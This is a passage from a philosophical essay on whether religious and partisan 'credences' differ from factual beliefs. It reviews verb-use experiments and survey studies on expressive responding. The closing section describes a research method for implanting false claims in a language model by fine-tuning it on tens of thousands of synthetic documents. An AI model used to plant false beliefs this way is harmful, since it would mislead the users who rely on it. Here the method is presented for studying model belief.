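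A test of whether Ross factually believes that dinosaurs died recently needs a question whose answer depends on their true age. Asking what date a laboratory will report for a rock wouldn't help, since anyone who knows the method can predict its results without trusting them. DNA, however, breaks down over time, so a bone a few thousand years old is far more likely to contain some than one 65 million years old. If Ross factually believes that dinosaurs died recently, he should think the odds of recovering their DNA are decent and be willing to spend his own money looking for it. If his denial of geology is a credence, he should consider the search a waste of money, at least when neither his church nor his colleagues are watching. He would have to commit himself before the search, because afterwards he could always say that Noah's flood had destroyed the DNA.

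### Fakers, fanatics and common believers

The philosopher Maarten Boudry and the biologist Jerry Coyne think that Van Leeuwen overlooks sincere believers. They accept that credence may describe some liberal churchgoers, but argue that other people really do believe in a six-day creation, or in virgins who await martyrs in paradise, and that what Van Leeuwen calls extremism is central to religion rather than fringe. They point to surveys in which at least half of Muslims in a range of countries said that the Qur'an should be read literally. They also cite the September 11 hijackers, who shaved and put on flower water before the attacks.

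Van Leeuwen replies that Boudry and Coyne recognise only two kinds of religious person, the faker and the fanatic. His model for the faker is the atheist clergy whom Dennett and Linda LaScola described in 2010, who no longer believe in God but keep up the pretence to protect their position. His fanatics are people with extremist credences. He thinks ordinary believers are neither, and that Boudry and Coyne treat them all as fanatics underneath.

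He tests this with rough arithmetic. There were about 1.6 billion Muslims when he wrote. If half of them read the Qur'an literally, and half of those are men, that makes 400 million men. If only 5% of these men factually believed that martyrs receive 72 virgins, there would be 20 million such believers. Yet the worst year on record had 545 suicide attacks worldwide. An estimated 40,000 people were fighting for ISIS, about 0.0033% of the 1.2 billion Sunnis it drew from.

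These numbers are good evidence against the claim that extremism is at the centre of religion. They are weak evidence against the one-attitude view, because using them that way requires assuming that a man who factually believed in a martyr's reward would try to earn it by violence. He may be equally sure that God punishes people who kill civilians, or he may have children to raise. Van Leeuwen also mentions that religious people facing death are at least as fearful as atheists. He explains this by saying that their factual belief that death is final is active, while their credence in an afterlife is inactive. But someone who factually believes in a last judgement also has reason to fear death.

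Parents who refuse medicine for a sick child and rely on prayer are a harder case for Van Leeuwen than suicide bombers. Given the figures for the infection, refusing a $200 doctor's visit makes sense only if the parents are more than 97% confident that prayer will work. The threshold falls to 87.5% if they also think that God will not help anyone who turns to a doctor, because seeing one then gives the child only a 90% chance of recovery. So a strong but ordinary belief in prayer, together with a belief about how God regards doctors, is enough to explain the refusal.

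Van Leeuwen counts unexplained illness as part of the religious setting, so he could say that the parents are acting on a credence in a setting where it is active. But on his theory, factual beliefs are active in that setting too. If the parents factually believed that medicine would save the child and that prayer would not, they would knowingly be letting the child die. It is much more natural to suppose that they factually believe that prayer will work, or have something close to extremist credence. The theory allows for both, so the case doesn't refute it, but it shows that the attitude to a doctrine can govern even a highly practical decision.

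Boudry and Coyne also object that the theory can't be falsified if a challenge to someone's identity can activate a credence. Van Leeuwen answers that researchers who look persistently will find circumstances in which a credence is relevant but doesn't guide behaviour, especially behaviour other than speech. If they persistently found none, he says, this prediction would be falsified. But the prediction is easy to satisfy, because ordinary beliefs also sometimes fail to guide people, as when someone who knows she is out of milk walks past a shop. It would distinguish credences from ordinary beliefs only if credences failed to guide behaviour more often than ordinary beliefs of the same strength.

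### How common each attitude is

Boudry and Coyne can point to the millions of people who affirm a doctrine, and Van Leeuwen can point to the tiny number who die for it, but neither number shows how many people factually believe it. Surveys record what people profess, and people with credences profess their doctrines as readily as people with factual beliefs. If most believers can't tell which attitude they have, asking them more carefully won't help. Counts of attacks and fighters limit how common violent fanaticism can be, but a peaceful person can factually believe every line of a creed. Schwitzgebel presents his view of how most American Christians handle conflicts with science as an expectation, not a finding.

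Schwitzgebel also doubts that there are two separate groups, because he suspects that attitudes in between are the normal case. He is himself the father who admires his daughter's eye for fashion, and he would start to feel anxious about whether he was right if she wanted a career in it. He was drawn to his own theory of belief in graduate school, before he knew most of the arguments against it, and he suspects that philosophers' views only partly guide what they do outside philosophy.

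Schwitzgebel expects such cases because he holds dispositionalism, the theory that believing something consists in being disposed to act, speak, feel and reason in certain ways. On this theory, belief and credence are overlapping sets of dispositions, much like courage and boldness. Making everyday plans around a claim is more central to belief, and affirming it in company is more central to credence, but ordinary believers typically affirm what they believe too. So nobody could be a perfect example of both someone who believes that Jesus rose from the dead and someone with the credence that he didn't. This would explain why the two attitudes seem to conflict even though they are not identical.

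Researchers could find out who is right by scoring many people's attitudes to many claims on the four marks of factual belief, using behaviour as well as answers. If the marks were independent and each was present in half of all attitudes, 12.5% of attitudes would have all four or none, and 37.5% would have exactly two. Van Leeuwen's view requires the share with all or none to be far higher than 12.5%. Schwitzgebel expects many attitudes to have each mark to some degree, so each mark should be scored on a scale rather than as present or absent.

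The choice of claims would strongly affect the result. A list containing only claims like "there is beer in the fridge" and the doctrine of the Trinity would almost guarantee two clusters. The list should also include claims that people care about and can't easily check, such as those about a child's talent or the merits of a favourite theory, because Schwitzgebel expects attitudes toward these to fall in between.

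## How speakers use "think" and "believe"

How people describe one another's beliefs may also provide evidence. If factual belief and religious credence differ, people who deal with both every day have reason to notice, because the difference would help them predict what others will do. They might then use different words for the two. Van Leeuwen and his collaborators have tested whether speakers use "think" for factual belief and "believe" for religious credence.

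### American English

In *Does "Think" Mean the Same Thing as "Believe"?*, Heiphetz, Landers and Van Leeuwen (2021) first searched a corpus of over 520 million words of American speech and writing. Forms of "think" are about six times as common in it as forms of "believe", yet "believe" came shortly before the phrase "that God is" 47 times and "think" only 13 times. Of the words that follow "believe that" far more often than chance would predict, about one in ten concerned religion or the supernatural, such as "miracles", "Allah" and "witches", while none of the words on the equivalent list for "think that" did.

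They then ran three experiments online. In the first, 75 people chose "think" or "believe" to complete 30 sentences. Half were religious, such as one about Zane and whether he "thinks" or "believes" that Jesus turned water into wine. The rest were about well-known facts, obscure facts or everyday life. In the second, 80 people completed the same sentences with any word they liked. In the third, 69 people read short stories in matched pairs. In one pair, Terry belongs to a church that teaches healing by prayer, while Kerry has often tried aspirin without success. Both refuse aspirin for a headache, and participants chose whether each woman "thinks" or "believes" that aspirin is not a cure.

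| Task | "Believe" in religious items | "Believe" in factual items |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one of the two verbs | 89% | 18% |
| Write any word | 51% | 8% |
| Choose a verb after a story, with the same final clause | 74% | 38% |

These differences are large, but in the free responses, where people could use any word, they used "think" about equally often for religious and factual items (about 15% of each). They used a word other than "think" or "believe" in 34% of religious items and 77% of factual ones. Often that word was "know", which appeared in 28% of factual items and 5% of religious ones. Someone who says that Fred knows something is agreeing with Fred, and only 40% of these participants said that God exists. Part of the contrast may therefore reflect which claims the participants themselves accepted.

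### Five countries

Some anthropologists think that religious "belief" is a Western and Christian idea. Christina Toren, who worked in Fiji, argued that researchers misrepresent people when they describe what those people know as belief. To see whether the English pattern holds elsewhere, Van Leeuwen, Weisman and Luhrmann repeated the three tasks in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu (*To Believe Is Not to Think*, 2021). Native speakers and anthropologists helped them choose counterparts to the English verbs, such as *rènwéi* and *xiāngxìn* in Mandarin, or *dwen* and *gye dzi* in Fante, a language of Ghana. The three tasks had 344, 388 and 328 participants.

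The table gives standardised regression coefficients, not differences in percentages, for the preference for "believe" in religious items. Zero would mean no preference.

| | Choose a verb | Write any word | Same final sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| United States | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Vanuatu | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| China | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Ghana | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

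All of these figures are statistically significant except the last one for Ghana, though Vanuatu's 0.08 only barely is. Van Leeuwen and colleagues suggest that many Ghanaians may hold religious ideas more matter-of-factly because talk about the supernatural is common there. The free responses fit both this suggestion and Toren's objection, because the Ghanaians were the only group to prefer their word for "know" to the other two verbs in religious sentences as well as factual ones.

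But the Ghanaian participants were rural adults who answered aloud, while the other four groups filled in paper surveys on college campuses, according to *"Think" and "believe" across cultures* (Van Leeuwen, Weisman and Luhrmann 2020), an earlier report of the same studies. A small follow-up with Ghanaian undergraduates seemed to find the preference. So the difference may be between students and villagers, or between writing and speech, rather than between countries. This matters for the claim that people across human cultures are aware of two attitudes, because the only sample from outside a university showed no preference in the best-controlled task. Vanuatu is also a less independent case than it looks, because the verbs tested there, *ting* and *bilif*, come from an English-based creole, and speakers may have inherited the contrast between them along with the words.

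### What else "believe" could signal

Hedging is a poor explanation for why participants used "believe" for religious attitudes. Both "think" and "believe" can be hedges, and someone who says "I believe the party is on Friday" is often less than sure. If participants chose "believe" to mark low confidence, the results would fit the idea that religious attitudes are weak beliefs. But Heiphetz and colleagues found no consistent tendency to use "believe" more for obscure facts than for well-known ones, and in the five-country study, people who had to choose a verb used "believe" more for well-known facts. This comparison mostly tests how sure the participant is, not the character. Nick may be certain that cassiterite is the chief source of tin even if the person reading about him has never heard of it. Later experiments asked about the character's certainty directly, and participants judged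 people who say "I believe" to be more certain than people who say "I think".

People used "believe" more for the religion that was more prominent where they lived, and this tendency was especially marked in the devout samples from Ghana and Vanuatu when people had to choose a verb. If "believe" also served to distance speakers from claims they disagree with, they should have used it more for religions other than their own. But a Christian might still say "believes" because some listeners won't share the faith, and none of the experiments varied who was listening.

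None of them controlled for formality either. A sentence about Christ dying for human sins is more solemn than one about noodles for dinner, and the Americans who had to choose a verb used "believe" least for everyday matters. The corpus gives some reason to doubt that formality explains the whole pattern. Religious words made up 17.6% of the list for "believe that" in transcribed speech but only 4.8% in academic writing, which is presumably more formal.

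Topic is harder to rule out as an explanation. The paired stories keep the final clause the same, and the five-country version matched them more closely by having Kerry learn about aspirin at a medical school, so that both women rely on what an institution taught them. But Terry's story still mentions a church and prayer, and the corpus shows that English speakers are used to hearing "believe" alongside such words. They may be following a convention, much as they say that a priest preaches and a professor lectures, though both are addressing an audience.

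Statements with the same final clause can also differ in content. Terry may mean that aspirin leaves the spiritual cause of illness untouched, while Kerry means that her head still hurts. This would fit Levy's content-based explanation in *There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes*.

### Loyalty in place of religion

Stories that aren't about religion can help separate attitude from religious vocabulary. In *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025) tested whether people distinguish beliefs that aim at truth from beliefs that serve something else, such as loyalty or identity. In their first study, 383 American adults each read one story. In one pair of stories, Adam doesn't accept a rumour that his old friend John stole from a charity. In one version he would accept John's guilt if he saw strong evidence, while in the other he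 would resist even then, because accepting it would feel like wronging John.

Across four such pairs, people's odds of choosing "believes" over "thinks" were about 2.4 times as high when the belief served something other than truth. In those versions, they were also more likely to say that the character simply believed the claim, rather than giving it some probability, and that he "decided to believe" it rather than "decided whether to believe" it. They judged the characters about equally certain in both versions, and the differences remained after the researchers controlled for certainty.

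Only one of the four pairs was about religious faith, so this is the best evidence that the use of "believe" isn't just a matter of its association with religious words. Yet religion seems to have an effect of its own. Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2024) tested both kinds of story in *Evidence for distinct cognitive attitudes of belief in theory of mind*, and found that a religious setting multiplied the odds of "believes" by about nine, while giving the belief an aim other than truth multiplied them by about three. The comparison is rough because the stories differ in other ways, but a convention of using "believe" with religious words could account for much of the gap.

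The second study in the 2025 paper tested the reverse inference with 723 people. Alex tells a survey company "I believe that there is alien life on earth", and Blaine says the same thing with "I think" instead of "I believe". Participants learned that one of the two would change their mind if the evidence went against them and the other would resist, and had to say which was which. On a scale from −3 to 3, they leaned towards Blaine by about 1.5 points as the one who would change, by 0.8 points as the one who followed the evidence, and by 0.4 points as the one who cared more about accuracy.

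These answers show that the verbs carry different associations, but the questions forced a contrast and gave participants little information besides the verb. Participants also thought Alex more certain by about 1.5 points, which is a problem because people who are more certain are generally harder to persuade. Vesga and colleagues report that the effects remain after controlling for certainty. However, they appear to have tested a regression's fitted values, which in an ordinary linear regression have the same average as the raw answers. If that is what they did, the test didn't remove the influence of certainty.

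In the third study, 740 people predicted behaviour. Some actions succeed only if the belief is true, such as anonymously giving $1,000 to scientists who study threats from alien life. Others succeed as signals whether or not the belief is true, such as becoming a spokesperson for alien enthusiasts. Participants rated the first kind of action 0.57 points closer to the "think" speaker than the second kind, and a difference of 0.43 points remained after controlling for certainty.

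But on average they expected the "believe" speaker to be more likely to do *both*. This fits poorly with Van Leeuwen's account, on which someone who holds a claim only as a credence should be reluctant to spend $1,000 on it when nobody will find out. Vesga and colleagues attribute the result to the greater certainty that people hear in "believe", and estimate that without it participants would expect the "think" speaker to be more likely to make the anonymous gift. Even so, participants took "I believe" to express a stronger commitment overall, especially to public display. This differs from the attitude Van Leeuwen describes, which has little influence on behaviour outside its own setting.

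### From words to minds

People can draw a useful distinction between things that do not differ in kind. Gardeners distinguish weeds from other plants, but weeds are not a botanical kind. Similarly, people may sort beliefs by what sustains them, even if all of them are the same attitude.

One such possibility is that Adam has an ordinary belief that would respond to evidence if loyalty didn't interfere. Vesga and colleagues call this masked belief and grant that their studies were not designed to rule it out. They argue, though, that it fits badly with research in which many people approved of loyal beliefs, since people would hardly approve of a distortion. But a person can admire a mother's faith in her son and still think it biased.

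Another possibility is that a belief like Adam's is an ordinary belief with some emotional or social importance added. Their reply relies on a 2013 study in which people often said that two people who disagree about religion can both be right. If religious beliefs don't aim at truth, as this suggests, they can't be ordinary beliefs with something added. The 2024 experiments weaken this reply because, when the content was the same in both conditions, people were no more likely to treat a religious or loyal belief as subjective. The researchers suggested that content had probably driven the earlier result.

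The mind could also contain two attitudes that ordinary speakers don't distinguish, as Van Leeuwen and colleagues say in the 2020 report. People long used "jade" for two minerals, for example. The Ghanaian result therefore doesn't refute the theory of credence. Van Leeuwen also claims that people typically don't notice the difference between their own credences and factual beliefs. This is compatible with the verb studies, because speakers can follow a pattern without being aware of it. English speakers say "big red ball" rather than "red big ball", but few could state the rule.

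A clearer test of the convention explanation would use stories that vary religion and openness to evidence independently. One pair of stories would describe two churchgoers, only one of whom would give up a doctrine if historians refuted it. Another pair would describe two people with a secular conviction who differ in the same way. Convention would explain the choice of verb if it depended only on whether the story was religious, whereas a choice that depended on how the person would respond to evidence would show that speakers track how people hold beliefs. The 2025 study includes the religious pair, but its main analysis combines that pair with the other three.

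Even then, the results would only cover how people describe others. Vesga and colleagues mention an earlier study in which one participant wrote "I believe we were created by a God" and another, a biologist, used "I think" for evolution. Researchers could ask a person which verb fits each of many claims and then observe how that person acts on them. Van Leeuwen's theory predicts that people will act on the claims they say they "think" in more settings than on those they say they "believe", even when they are equally confident of both.

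## Partisan answers to factual questions

Van Leeuwen extends his theory to politics by comparing a history student who misread his textbook with a committed Maoist. Both deny that Mao's policies caused a famine. They would give the same answer in a survey, so the difference between the student's factual belief and the Maoist's credence has to show in other ways. The theory predicts that the student will drop the claim at once if someone points out the right page of the textbook, while the Maoist will keep it. Their inferences should also differ if each could win a prize for the best estimate of how many people born in a Chinese province in 1950 were still alive in 1965. The student, if nobody has corrected him, should leave famine deaths out of the calculation. A Maoist who knows the records and denies the famine only as a credence should quietly include them. If he leaves them out, he probably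 factually believes what he says.

Under the 2014 criterion of special authority, the Maoist counts as religious rather than as a secular ideologue, because his movement revered Mao and took its doctrine from him. Van Leeuwen does call his attitude a religious credence. But Levy notes in *Believing in Shmeliefs* (2024) that the 2023 book drops this criterion. Without it, religious and ideological credence differ in little except subject matter.

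### Why a doubtful claim makes a good badge

On Van Leeuwen's 2023 account, credences help to mark out a group. A well-supported claim is of little use for this because outsiders would accept it too, as Schwitzgebel notes in his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Van Leeuwen had already argued in 2014 that the strangeness of a claim, like the pain of a ritual, makes it a more credible sign of allegiance.

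This may explain why groups favour doubtful claims, but ordinary beliefs could serve the same purpose. Levy describes theories on which people genuinely believe such claims, though mainly to belong to a group. He also cites Daniel Williams, who suggested in 2022 that publicly committing to a claim outsiders find absurd damages a person's reputation with them, which makes it harder to leave the group. Williams thinks this works only if members treat the claim as a real belief in many contexts.

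A belief held for the sake of belonging would resist evidence but still guide action, whereas a credence should stop guiding action once the person's identity is no longer at stake. To tell them apart, researchers need a setting where accuracy matters more than loyalty, and the simplest way to create one is to pay for correct answers.

### Paying for accuracy

In American surveys, supporters of the president's party often report better economic conditions than its opponents do. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues tested whether such gaps reflect different beliefs in two experiments, reported in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015). In the first, one group answered factual questions about politics as usual, while the other also entered a raffle for an Amazon gift card, with chances of winning that depended on how many answers they got right (Marginal Revolution, *Partisan Bias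 Diminishes When Partisans Pay*, 2013). The second experiment paid some people both for correct answers and for admitting that they didn't know.

Mother Jones' *Using Cash Rewards to Make Partisans Less Partisan* (2013) quotes the working paper's results. Paying participants for correct answers reduced the partisan gaps by about 55% in one experiment and 60% in the other. Paying them for "don't know" answers as well reduced the gaps by about 80%.

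Bullock and colleagues designed the experiments around a model in which people like to cheer for their party but can also be paid for accuracy. A made-up example shows why paying for "don't know" matters. Suppose a correct answer earns $1, and a Republican gets 20 cents' worth of satisfaction from giving the answer that flatters her party. If she is 90% sure the unflattering answer is correct, she will give it, because it is worth 90 cents to her and the flattering answer is worth only 30 (a 10% chance of the dollar plus the satisfaction). If she has no idea which is right, the flattering answer is worth 70 cents and the unflattering one 50, so the reward for a correct answer doesn't change what she says. But if "don't know" earns 75 cents, she will choose that.

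So some of the gap came from people who knew they had no belief about the matter. Such people are usually hard to identify in ordinary surveys. According to *Measurement Gap*, a paper on how surveys measure political knowledge, an analysis of 180 media polls found that fewer than 9% offered an explicit "don't know" or "not sure", and that most of the questions presented the fact as a matter of opinion.

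Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked questions about the economy in two nationally representative surveys. Some respondents earned a dollar or two for a correct answer, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Paying Survey Respondents Could Mean Better Answers* (2016). Others instead saw a message about how important accurate answers were to the researchers. According to an earlier abstract quoted in Washington Monthly, the payment and the message each cut partisan differences by about half. Prior and colleagues conclude that many partisans treat questions about economic conditions as matters of opinion unless motivated to do otherwise.

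Partisan gaps in answers to factual questions may sometimes reflect differences in factual belief. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, which provides evidence that Americans' divided views of the economy after Donald Trump's return to the presidency may be sincere. If they are, researchers cannot assume that a partisan answer is a credence just because it is partisan.

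Bullock and colleagues argued in the working paper that partisan survey answers threaten democratic accountability less than they seem to. Bet On It's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* objects that real elections resemble the unpaid condition, because a single vote is very unlikely to decide the result, so a biased voter loses nothing. Van Leeuwen's Principle of Immunity excuses credences from needing evidence as long as they stay in their appropriate setting, so if people vote on their ideological credences, he has to say whether a polling booth is such a setting.

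### What a smaller gap can mean

The most obvious explanation for the effect of payment is that people had been saying things they didn't think were true, which researchers call expressive responding. Someone who does this may have only one cognitive attitude to the claim, a factual belief that it is false, along with a desire to support her side.

On Van Leeuwen's theory, the respondent who wasn't paid for correct answers may have held the claim after all, but as an ideological credence. A question about the economy under her own party's president tests her loyalty, which activates the credence. A prize for the correct answer makes the same question a bet, so she relies on her factual beliefs instead. Similarly, in his example of a pizza shop that gives a discount for correctly answering Napoleon trivia, a person who likes to imagine being Napoleon still gives the true answers.

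An approaching election seems to have the opposite effect to money. Nieman Lab reports a study in which people saw one true and one false news story and picked the one they thought more likely to be true. Outside an election, they were 4% more likely to choose the true story if it favoured their party. In the days before the 2020 presidential election, this rose to 11%. The increase could reflect a credence that campaigns activate, a stronger urge to cheer for their party, or a few weeks of hearing mostly one side's news.

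Levy points out that payment may not reveal what people believe, because respondents who want the money may give the answer they think the experimenter considers true. For example, a Republican who distrusts official statistics could believe that unemployment is rising and still give the government's figure to earn the dollar. The on-screen appeals reduced the gap without any money, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. But a message about what matters to the researchers could also prompt people to say what they think the researchers believe.

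Some respondents may also have had no attitude on the question before they were asked. Levy notes that many make up their answers on the spot. Someone who has never heard the claim that Hillary Clinton gave uranium to Russia may say it is true because it sounds like something Clinton would do. This respondent isn't lying, but she has no lasting belief or credence about the claim either.

### Two photographs of a crowd

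A question whose answer anyone can see avoids some of these problems. In January 2017 the White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, claimed that Trump's inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever. Schaffner and Luks (2017), in *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, surveyed 1,388 American adults over the next two days. Everyone saw two photographs, one of the crowd at Trump's inauguration and one of the visibly larger crowd at Barack Obama's. Half had to match each photograph to its inauguration, while the other half only had to say which photograph had more people in it.

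| Wrong answers | Trump voters | Clinton voters | Non-voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inauguration is which? | 41% | 8% | 21% |
| Which photo has more people? | 15% | 2% | 3% |

People who got the first question wrong may just have been guessing in their party's favour. The second question is almost too easy to need guessing, and Levy considers the result extremely strong evidence of insincerity. Some people give silly answers to surveys for fun, and he mentions the blogger Scott Alexander's joking estimate that about 4% will say yes to a question about lizardmen ruling the world. But only 3% of non-voters got the second question wrong, which suggests that joke answers account for only a small part of the Trump voters' 15%, unless Trump voters are much more likely to give them.

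The 15% may understate how willing people were to answer falsely, because only those who recognised the photographs had a reason to. A Trump voter who thought the fuller photograph was Trump's could support him by telling the truth. In the other half of the sample, 59% of Trump voters matched the photographs correctly. If the two halves were alike, the 15% who answered falsely would be about a quarter of the Trump voters who had to choose between loyalty and accuracy. This is a rough estimate, since some of the other 41% may have recognised the photographs and mismatched them on purpose.

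The figures also illustrate why a false answer signals political allegiance better than a true one. Trump voters gave the false answer 7.5 times as often as Clinton voters, but they gave the true answer nearly as often (85% compared with 98%). A listener can therefore infer a good deal about a speaker's politics from the false answer but almost nothing from the true one.

Ross and Levy (2023), in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, repeated the study more than two years after the inauguration and found the same result, though the effect was smaller. The poster abstract *Do people lie about their beliefs to express support for their in-group?* says that they registered their plans in advance, which Schaffner and Luks had not done. *Expressive responding* (Dolan, 2024) reports that 1,018 people took part in October 2019, and that Republicans again chose the wrong photograph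 more often than Democrats. Strongly identified Republicans did so more often than those who only leaned Republican. People who chose it were also more likely to endorse the claim that Obama is the Antichrist. That might be another expressive answer, but people who answer surveys as a joke could produce the same correlation.

### A lie or a second attitude

The photographs make it hard to think that these people factually believed their answers, but this doesn't show that they were lying. A defender of Van Leeuwen could say that they held "Trump drew the bigger crowd" as a credence that guided their answer even though they could see which crowd was larger. Similarly, a Catholic can call the wafer the body of Christ while noticing that it tastes like bread.

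A person can tell a lie with no attitude to its content except disbelief. To have a credence, she must regard actions it guides as virtuous, and it should keep guiding her when the subject comes up again. People with credences also usually think they mean what they profess. This last difference is less clear than it sounds because, according to the 2023 book as Levy quotes it, people are typically aware "at some level" that they don't believe their credences.

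One multiple-choice question can't show whether an attitude lasts or how the person regards it. Dolan describes a more informative study, in which many Trump supporters in Florida repeated Trump's criticism that voting by mail invites fraud, but kept voting that way and misrepresented what they had done and intended to do. Someone with a credence that mail-in voting is fraudulent might well keep voting by mail, but a false report about how she voted looks much more like an ordinary lie.

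To separate the explanations, researchers could test the same people's responses to a partisan claim in several ways. For example, the claim might be that car thefts in a city have doubled under its mayor, when they have actually fallen. The researchers would first ask about it without payment, then offer a reward for the correct answer. Later, participants would decide how much of their own money to spend on insuring a car parked in that city. The value of the insurance to them would depend on actual thefts, not on what the researchers think.

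The last measure is a hidden count. Half the respondents see four unrelated statements, while the other half see the same four plus the claim about car thefts. Each person reports only how many statements they accept. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% accept the claim, but nobody can tell which individuals do. A person who only wants to be seen supporting her party therefore has less reason to include the claim in her count.

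| Why someone gives the partisan answer unpaid | Answer when paid | Insurance | Hidden count |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is lying to support her side | Thefts have fallen | Buys less | Leaves the claim out |
| She has a credence, but factually believes that thefts have fallen | Thefts have fallen | Buys less | Includes the claim |
| She factually believes the claim, but guesses what the researchers think | Thefts have fallen | Buys more | Includes the claim |

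The hidden count would have to follow something that engages people's political identity, such as an attack on their party. Otherwise, a credence might be inactive and be mistaken for a lie. Asking again after a few weeks would help identify people who make up their answers on the spot. Van Leeuwen's refrigerator-light problem doesn't undermine this part of the test, because it is meant to activate the credence.

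### Strange claims that people take on trust

Levy agrees that some political answers are insincere, but argues that many strange claims are ordinary beliefs. Whether a claim seems bizarre to a person depends on her prior beliefs and on whom she trusts. He gives the example of people who think the risks of the COVID vaccine outweigh its benefits. A small minority of genuine experts say so, and a person who thinks the mainstream is fatally compromised may reasonably listen to them.

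In a made-up example, two people hear a doctor say that the vaccine does more harm than good, and each thinks the doctor is ten times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false. Anna starts with odds of 1 to 20 that it is true, while Ben starts with odds of 1 to 2. The doctor's statement raises Anna's odds to 1 to 2, or about 33% confidence, and Ben's to 5 to 1, or about 83%. Then health officials deny the claim. Anna thinks a denial is ten times as likely if the claim is false, so her confidence falls to about 5%. Ben thinks the officials would deny it either way, so his confidence stays at about 83%. Both have updated correctly, given their starting odds and their views of the doctor and the officials.

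Levy adds that a source's prestige is evidence, because successful people have probably been relying on fairly accurate beliefs. True stories can also be improbable in advance. For example, the official account of the September 11 attacks requires 19 men to coordinate the hijacking of four planes, and he doesn't find that obviously more plausible than some conspiracy theories. He thinks people often rely on their sources to tell them what follows from beliefs like these, as they do with religious doctrines. Someone who believes 5G phone networks are dangerous will therefore worry only about the dangers those sources mention.

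Levy doesn't think that a vague grasp of what people profess always explains why they fail to act on it. Pizzagate, the theory that senior Democrats were abusing kidnapped children, obviously implied that someone should free the children, yet people who professed it didn't act. Levy calls some attitudes of this kind "shmeliefs". A shmelief begins as playful imagining, and the person becomes so absorbed in it that she mistakes it for a belief. It can survive reflection because it has a real belief at its core. If a woman who says the election was stolen asks herself whether she really believes it, she may think of the several people charged with illegal voting. She does believe they were charged, and this reassures her enough to return to the more exciting claim.

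So Levy accepts a second attitude in some political cases, but he thinks Van Leeuwen overestimates how common such attitudes are. He explains most religious cases by their content.

The best reply to Levy's argument from testimony and priors comes from the payment experiments. Paying people doesn't give them new testimony or change their priors, so it shouldn't change a belief based on them. Levy can answer that paid respondents were only reporting what they thought the experimenter believed, but this doesn't easily explain why the partisan gap shrank further when "don't know" also earned money. Someone confident in the partisan answer would have no reason to say "don't know" unless she thought the researchers disagreed with it and she couldn't tell which answer they wanted.

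This reply shows that many partisan answers are not confident beliefs, but it doesn't show that they are credences, because people who switched may have been cheering or guessing. It also doesn't explain the roughly 20% of the gap that remained when both kinds of answer earned money. The partisans responsible for that remaining gap may well have had ordinary beliefs from sources they trusted.

Researchers could check this by looking at how people treat a source after it makes an obvious mistake. If a supporter trusts a politician because he seems well informed, learning that he was wrong about the size of a crowd should make her less confident in what he says about unemployment. If she repeats his claims mainly to show which side she is on, the mistake shouldn't matter much.

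## False facts trained into a language model

Researchers can train a false claim into one copy of a language model, leave another copy alone, and ask both the same questions. They can't run a comparable experiment on people, because they can't make a history student misread his textbook or erase his memory before asking him again in a different setting. As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, a model also starts each conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier ones. Researchers can therefore give one copy both versions of a story, whereas no participant in Astuti's study of the Vezo heard both.

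A language model is a program that calculates how probable each possible next word in a text is. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are often parts of words.) After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability. To write, the program picks a probable word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It turns each word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the lists through many layers of computation that mix in information from earlier words.

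Developers first train a model on a huge amount of ordinary text, repeatedly adjusting its parameters slightly to make the actual next word more probable. Fine-tuning is a later, smaller round of training on selected text, often answers that people have rated highly. A probe is a separate, much simpler program whose only input is the model's activations. Researchers train it on the activations produced by statements they know to be true or false, then use it to judge whether the model represents a new statement as true. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to working out from a brain scan alone whether someone believes a claim.

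### The three marks in a model

There seems to be no published attempt to apply Van Leeuwen's distinction to language models, so the following versions of his marks are an adaptation. A model treats a claim as people treat their factual beliefs if:

- the claim shapes what the model writes in every prompt, task and fiction where it is relevant;
- the claim supplies unstated premises in stories and hypotheses that never mention it;
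- the model gives the claim up in response to evidence, but not in response to mere insistence.

Suppose researchers have trained a model on the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. If the model has the first mark, it will use 450°F when a user asks for code to bake a cake in a smart oven. If it has the second, it will continue a story about a beginner who sets the oven to 350°F by having the cake come out underdone. If it has the third, it will change its answer when given a report of careful baking tests, but not when a user merely repeats that it is wrong.

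The third mark is stricter than Van Leeuwen's, because he allows things other than evidence to influence factual belief. The stricter version is necessary because language models often agree with whatever a user asserts, and such agreement could otherwise make a model seem very responsive to evidence.

Van Leeuwen's definition of evidential vulnerability also can't carry over unchanged. Every chain in it ends in perception or in a recognised contradiction, and a text-only model can't look in the garage for the bike. A prompt is more like testimony than perception, and it may be fiction. A text-only model stays roughly in line with the physical world mostly because it was trained on the writing of people who can perceive that world. Training therefore has the role that natural selection has in Van Leeuwen's account of intuitive beliefs, which guide people everywhere although evidence hardly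 shifts them. So a claim that a model has learned could resist evidence without being anything like a credence. The comparison with natural selection is loose, since the training text includes novels and mistakes, and a little more training can reverse what a model has learned.

### Forty thousand documents about a false claim

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply models take up false claims. They used 24 claims, ranging from the absurd to the quite plausible, and usually trained one claim at a time into Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose parameters anyone can download. Their main method has three steps:

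1. They write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with supporting details. For a claim about stock traders and Fibonacci numbers, these include an invented researcher and an invented study of 14 million trades.
2. Another language model turns this description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, each about 500 tokens long.
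3. They mix these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tune the model to predict the text.

For comparison, they also tried stating the claim in a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. They had a model write 20 prompts and used the most convincing one. They also tried editing the model's parameters directly, but this mostly failed.

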